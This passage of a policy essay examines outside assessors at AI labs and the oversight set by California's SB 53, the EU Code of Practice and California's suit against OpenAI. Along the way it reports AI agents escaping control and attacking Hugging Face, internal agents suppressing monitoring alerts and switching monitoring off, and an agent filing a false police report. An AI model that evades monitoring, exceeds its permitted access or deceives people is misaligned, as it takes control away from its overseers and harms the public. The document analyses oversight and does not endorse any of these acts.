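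Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. But if an engineer said that a manager had dismissed a warning in a meeting where nobody took notes, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

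The right to describe such limits is therefore valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce also plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would make any refusal of a reasonable request public.

Delaying the publication of a finding can be legitimate. If an assessor discovers a jailbreak that works on almost every dangerous question, publishing it before the developer has a fix would help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security flaws like this, but treats most problems with a model's behaviour differently. Withholding a finding that managers ignore alerts would be harder to justify, since attackers could do little with it.

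METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to upset a developer. But it still needs developers to give it access, and they might not invite it back after a harsh report. Goodfire has a more obvious conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but their main readers are the researchers Goodfire is helping, so its team is closer to the first line of defence than to an independent check.

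Companies also have reasonable security concerns about giving outside assessors access. METR disclosed two incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having assessors work on company computers in company offices reduces this risk and makes deeper access easier to justify.

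### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators station inside the largest banks to read internal records and question staff throughout the year. METR's team also works on site and has daily contact with staff, but it depends on Anthropic's permission, while bank examiners have legal authority. Examiners can demand a bank's records and question people under oath, and their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers.

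Assessors can publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over American bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Confidentiality matters less for examiners because regulators can force a bank to fix a problem that the public never hears about. An embedded assessor has no such power and depends on persuading the board, or on customers, investors and lawmakers reading the report. Redaction therefore reduces an assessor's influence much more than confidentiality reduces an examiner's.

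How well internal audit works is hard to tell, even in banking. Schuett lists studies of different kinds of organisation that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Large banks offer few comparisons because regulators expect all of them to have an audit function.

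Internal auditing failed at the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that its internal auditors had generally rated the controls on sales practices as effective and had not tried to find the root cause of the misconduct. The auditors had checked whether the bank caught and punished employees who cheated, but the larger problem was the targets. An auditor at an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking that staff respond to every alert but not examining the release schedule that keeps causing the alerts.

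Examiners with legal powers can also fail to get problems fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Embedded assessors will face the same problem and cannot order companies to act, so their agreements should at least require managers to answer each finding by a fixed date and let the assessors return to check the fix.

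## California and European law: when a commitment becomes a duty

Governments, unlike embedded assessors, can order an AI company to fix a problem. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice details one way to do so.

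### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature passed the law in September 2025. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train an equally powerful model under lighter rules.

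A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can no longer legally drop a promise without explanation.

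Before or when it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

These duties concern only *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Grok's sexualised images and the Tumbler Ridge shooting both fall outside this definition.

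A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
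- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the last of these, which excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that it was testing the agents for hacking, and California could answer that the test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Oddly, a law about catastrophic AI risk leaves it unclear whether one of the most serious AI incidents so far qualifies.

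The law exempts the individual reports from public disclosure, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

### Protection for staff who report risks

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and brief directors and officers every quarter. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised companies that they might need to revise their employment agreements and personnel policies as well as their reporting channels.

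The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the July attack may well have qualified. But the law would only have protected them from retaliation, and their complaint was that their warning led to no action.

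Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is little money for these companies. Suppose a developer promises a monitoring system that costs $20 million a year and never builds it. If a court treated this as one violation, and the developer had a 50% chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine would be $500,000, a fortieth of what it saved in a year. Bad publicity and the threat of further lawsuits probably deter companies more than the fine does.

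### The European Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with *systemic risk*. The AI Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires all of these providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply, while others must show it another way. Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

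The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

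The Code covers several steps that most companies' own frameworks neglect. After release, signatories must keep collecting evidence on whether a model's risks are still acceptable, for example from user feedback, incident reports and bug bounties. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards if one exists. They need not give this access if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

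The Code requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight by the board, ownership by executives, support and monitoring by a risk function, and assurance, for instance by internal audit. This is close to the three lines model. The company must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. SB 53 has no such requirement. How much is enough is open to argument, but a regulator can ask for the budget when checking whether a company has complied.

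The time a company has to submit a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

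The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike California's definition, the European definition clearly includes a serious cyberattack in which nobody is hurt. It is less certain whether it covers an attack by a model the company never released.

### How OpenAI turned the duties into jobs

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code.

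| Duty | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Say who is responsible | OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk |
| Decide whether a risk is acceptable | Staff write a justification, informed by the Safety Advisory Group and sometimes by outside experts, and note what could make it invalid |
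| Handle incidents | An incident plan covers how staff rank a problem and whom they tell; response teams look for the root cause and check whether OpenAI must report it |
| Keep the framework current | The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Check the framework | OpenAI assesses it at least once every 12 months |

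The incident plan could have helped in May, when news of the agents' message board did not reach OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI lists employee reports among the ways it detects incidents, and the plan has procedures for notifying the right teams. But the framework was published that same month, and staff mishandled two more warnings in the following weeks, so they evidently did not always use the procedures.

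OpenAI does not mention a budget or staff numbers for any of this work, though the full version for European regulators may cover them. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" input from outsiders, which leaves it free to decide when to involve them. The annual check is internal. OpenAI promises a plan to correct any breach of the European Code that the check finds, but the framework contains no matching promise for SB 53.

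OpenAI says the newer framework applies relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The older one is stricter in some respects. It applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, and in it OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. The newer framework mainly restricts deployment. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

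The newer framework also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks OpenAI considers, and it sorts models into three tiers of risk. For cybersecurity, the Tier 3 definition repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its official framework. OpenAI has two documents and has named the newer one as its official framework. Its promise to halt development is in the older one, so California may find that promise harder to enforce.

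### Two accusations under SB 53

A nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

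OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

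OpenAI may have intended this meaning from the start, but it published the clarification alongside the model that the clarification excused. An unclear promise does little to restrain a company that can decide what it means once it becomes inconvenient.

The September accusation concerned the newer framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for three releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework. It said it was confident that it complied with the law.

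The omission hardly matters for cybersecurity, because anyone who knows that Astra is rated Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. It matters more for loss of control, which has no equivalent rating and which the July attack had just made prominent. OpenAI could still argue that it kept its word without assigning any tiers, because it promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and did not clearly promise to publish the result.

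Neither accusation is a legal finding. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July attack and similar incidents. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes all its factual allegations "on information and belief". No court has tested them. The main ones are that OpenAI:

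- knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after removing safeguards that its public models have
- ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped
- misled customers and the public about its monitoring and the security of its tests, and did not follow its own internal policies
- obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about

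OpenAI's own account supports part of this, since the company has acknowledged that its monitors did not cover the tests and that it should have acted sooner on some of the warnings. "Knowingly" is harder to prove, and the two employees' emails to executives could become important evidence. The two accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI, by its own claim, learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI has said that it traced the attack to its agents itself and then told Hugging Face.

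The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How serious this gap is depends on what counts as losing control and on whether OpenAI was still investigating the undisclosed incidents.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection from them. Making the public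 pay would be an example of a company bearing too small a share of the losses it causes.

California is asking the court to end the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, and order restitution and the surrender of any profits OpenAI made from those practices. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can instead count misleading statements, which companies make in much larger numbers. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

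Court orders could matter more than the money. A judge could in principle require OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, which would give OpenAI a duty it had not written for itself. Such an order would be hard to draft, because monitoring methods change within months and judges are not experts in them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new procedure for identifying misaligned agents, and said it would keep working with the attorney general.

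Other labs have had similar incidents, which may help OpenAI show that it was not unusually careless. But those incidents are no defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The independent report covered only questions that OpenAI had agreed to, and a state can use a subpoena to investigate other questions.

Boone also notes OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If the agents used deception to do this, the case comes closer than the July attack to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

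### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, gave the main objection to SB 53 when he told Forlini that it is "totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are". A company that promises to review serious alerts within 30 minutes breaks the law if it takes 40, while one that promises "timely" review probably complies even if it takes a day. The most careful company, which would make the most precise promises, therefore takes on the most legal risk, and lawyers will advise companies to write "timely" instead.

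OpenAI's phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and its choice to put its softer document under the law both fit this prediction. They don't prove it, because companies have other reasons to avoid specific commitments. xAI and Google DeepMind had also replaced specific commitments with vaguer ones in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 sets minimum contents for a developer's framework, which must cover thresholds and internal use. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework. But it requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject, and a developer can accurately describe a poor approach. The European Code goes further by specifying some of the substance, such as who must have resources and how soon to report a cyberattack.

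Outside review would deal with vagueness more directly, because a reviewer can ask whether a "timely" response was quick enough. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. The Code requires them in many cases, and the AI Office can run its own tests. A company in Europe that commits to "appropriate" safeguards has to persuade a regulator that those safeguards are appropriate.

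California had considered stricter rules in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required extensive testing and a means of shutting models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But precise rules can become outdated. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests in 2024, it would have chosen some that the latest models now pass with perfect scores.

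Liability is the reply that depends least on what a company wrote. Vague wording is no defence to a nuisance claim, which depends on what the company did. Private groups are suing too. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before the state's suit, four nonprofits ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They cite incidents such as an AI agent submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. But liability usually comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

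SB 53 on its own seems to favour vague promises. It is still useful, because an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor can compare a published framework with what the company did, and everyone can read any evasive wording. Regulators who can judge the substance of a company's risk management, and courts that can award damages, give the company a stronger incentive to do that work.

### New York and Congress

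Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

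Congress could override both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with a clause in the annual defence bill. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a letter in which 36 attorneys general objected. Congress left the clause out.

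President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit can stop a state from enforcing it. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that by May 2026 the department and xAI had both sued Colorado, arguing that its AI law was unconstitutional. SB 53 was still in force when the Midas Project made its second accusation in September 2026.

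Companies reasonably object to following different rules in every state. A single federal standard could solve that, and could also be stricter than SB 53. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, American developers would be left with only their voluntary promises and European requirements. California's case against OpenAI might still survive, because the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. That would depend on whether Congress overrode only laws written for AI or also barred the use of older laws against AI companies.
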